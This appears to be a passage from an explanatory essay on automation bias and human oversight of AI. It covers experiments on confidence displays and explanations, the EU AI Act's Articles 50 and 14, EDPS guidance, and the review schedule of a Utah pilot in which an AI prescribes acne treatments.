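The table suggests some reasons. The aid's accuracy fell by 41 points between easy and hard problems, while its displayed confidence fell by only about ten. Even on hard problems, the aid was right more often than not, so a low confidence score gave students no reason to reject its advice unless they could do better themselves. Students in both groups also followed the aid less on hard problems, so they seem to have learned something about its reliability from their own scores. A confidence display might help more if it sometimes fell below 50%,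 or if people had no other feedback. With about 28 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Pharmer and colleagues note that their result goes against a 2023 meta-analysis, in which making automation more transparent generally improved people's accuracy. Experiments with AI explanations have been less encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

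Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered a way to reconcile these results. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than solving the maze, and people also relied on the AI less when more money was at stake. The inequality predicts this, since a good explanation makes checking easier. A line drawn through the maze lets someone check the answer at a glance, while a confidence score of 67% is only an estimate of how often the aid is right.

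### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with presence in Article 50 and with checking in Article 14.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to it, but need not explain why they are using it. Organisations must also label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. AI-generated content must carry marks that other software can detect, and a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary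 code suggests icons for deepfakes, fully AI-generated content and partly altered content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content*.

Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't cover systems that work only in the background. A load-control programme that changes a thermostat's setting without interacting with the owner would probably fall outside it, even if the programme used AI. Article 50 therefore helps chatbot users most, though they usually already know what they are talking to, and helps people near embedded systems least. Data-protection law requires companies to tell people when they collect personal data, but companies often do this in a privacy notice that few people read.

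*Article 14*, in the current text given by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, a tendency the law calls automation bias.

None of this is binding yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

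Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 for requiring awareness of automation bias instead of a reduction in it. A paragraph in a provider's manual may not reduce the bias, since students in Skitka's study received a similar warning and still followed most of their aid's wrong directives.

Article 14 also gives this duty to the company that supplies the system, but the organisation that uses it controls the overseers' workload and training. A regulator would find the bias hard to prove, because one bad decision could have many causes and people may disagree about what the right decision was.

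Laux and Ruschemeier think technical standards could fix much of this. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a standard could require designs that reflect current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but expect the EU to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper.

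Testing may be more affordable than some suppose, at least where an organisation already has people reviewing AI decisions. Planting 80 wrong recommendations among a team's ordinary cases would give a usable estimate of how many errors the team catches at its normal workload. It would also give a regulator more evidence than a single disputed decision. A checklist of design features, which could easily have included confidence scores, would be a weaker safeguard because a design that works in one task can fail in another.

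The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the others.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a person to an automated process is unlikely on its own to prevent harm. Besides making sure operators know a system's limits, organisations should build in safeguards that stop it from working outside them. A benefits system, for example, should pass a claim to a person when the income records conflict, which might have helped some of the people caught up in Robodebt. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

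The EDPS also recommends that systems show confidence scores to help operators judge their output. The ship experiment is a reason to test these scores with the operators who will use them before treating them as a safeguard.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member didn't reduce the number of missed events, but those pairs shared the task. Two people who check separately, without knowing each other's answer, should do better, although both could still defer to the machine.

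### Review that thins out by schedule

In a Utah pilot, physicians review less of an AI's work as it treats more patients. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

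This is a sensible use of a doctor's time if the early reviews show that errors are rare. If a perfect reviewer found no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly three divided by the number of cases). After 500 cases without errors, the limit would be about 0.6%. But a doctor who has just approved 99 good prescriptions may check the next one less carefully, and if the doctor catches only half of the errors, those limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

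The weekly sample has to do a different job, which is to catch a problem that starts later. Suppose that the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, that an update makes it wrong for 2% of them, and that the doctor checks 20 cases and spots 80% of the errors in them. The chance of finding at least one error in a given week is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.8)²⁰ ≈ 28%

The doctor would need about ten weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one wrong prescription, and by then about 200 patients would have received one. Checking 100 cases a week would shorten this to about two weeks, with about 40 patients affected.

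Whether 200 wrong prescriptions is too many depends on what happens to those patients. If most of them use an ineffective cream for a few weeks and then see a doctor, checking a small sample of cases may be enough. A small sample would not be enough if the AI sometimes mistook a more serious condition for acne. To find out, someone would have to follow up patients whose cases no doctor had reviewed.

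Nolla and the state could also measure how well the reviewing doctor catches errors. They could plant wrong prescriptions in the sample, or have a second doctor choose treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. They would then know whether a week with no reported errors meant the AI had done well or the reviewer had stopped looking closely. A major update to the AI would be a good reason to return to full review, because the first 500 cases would have come from a different system.
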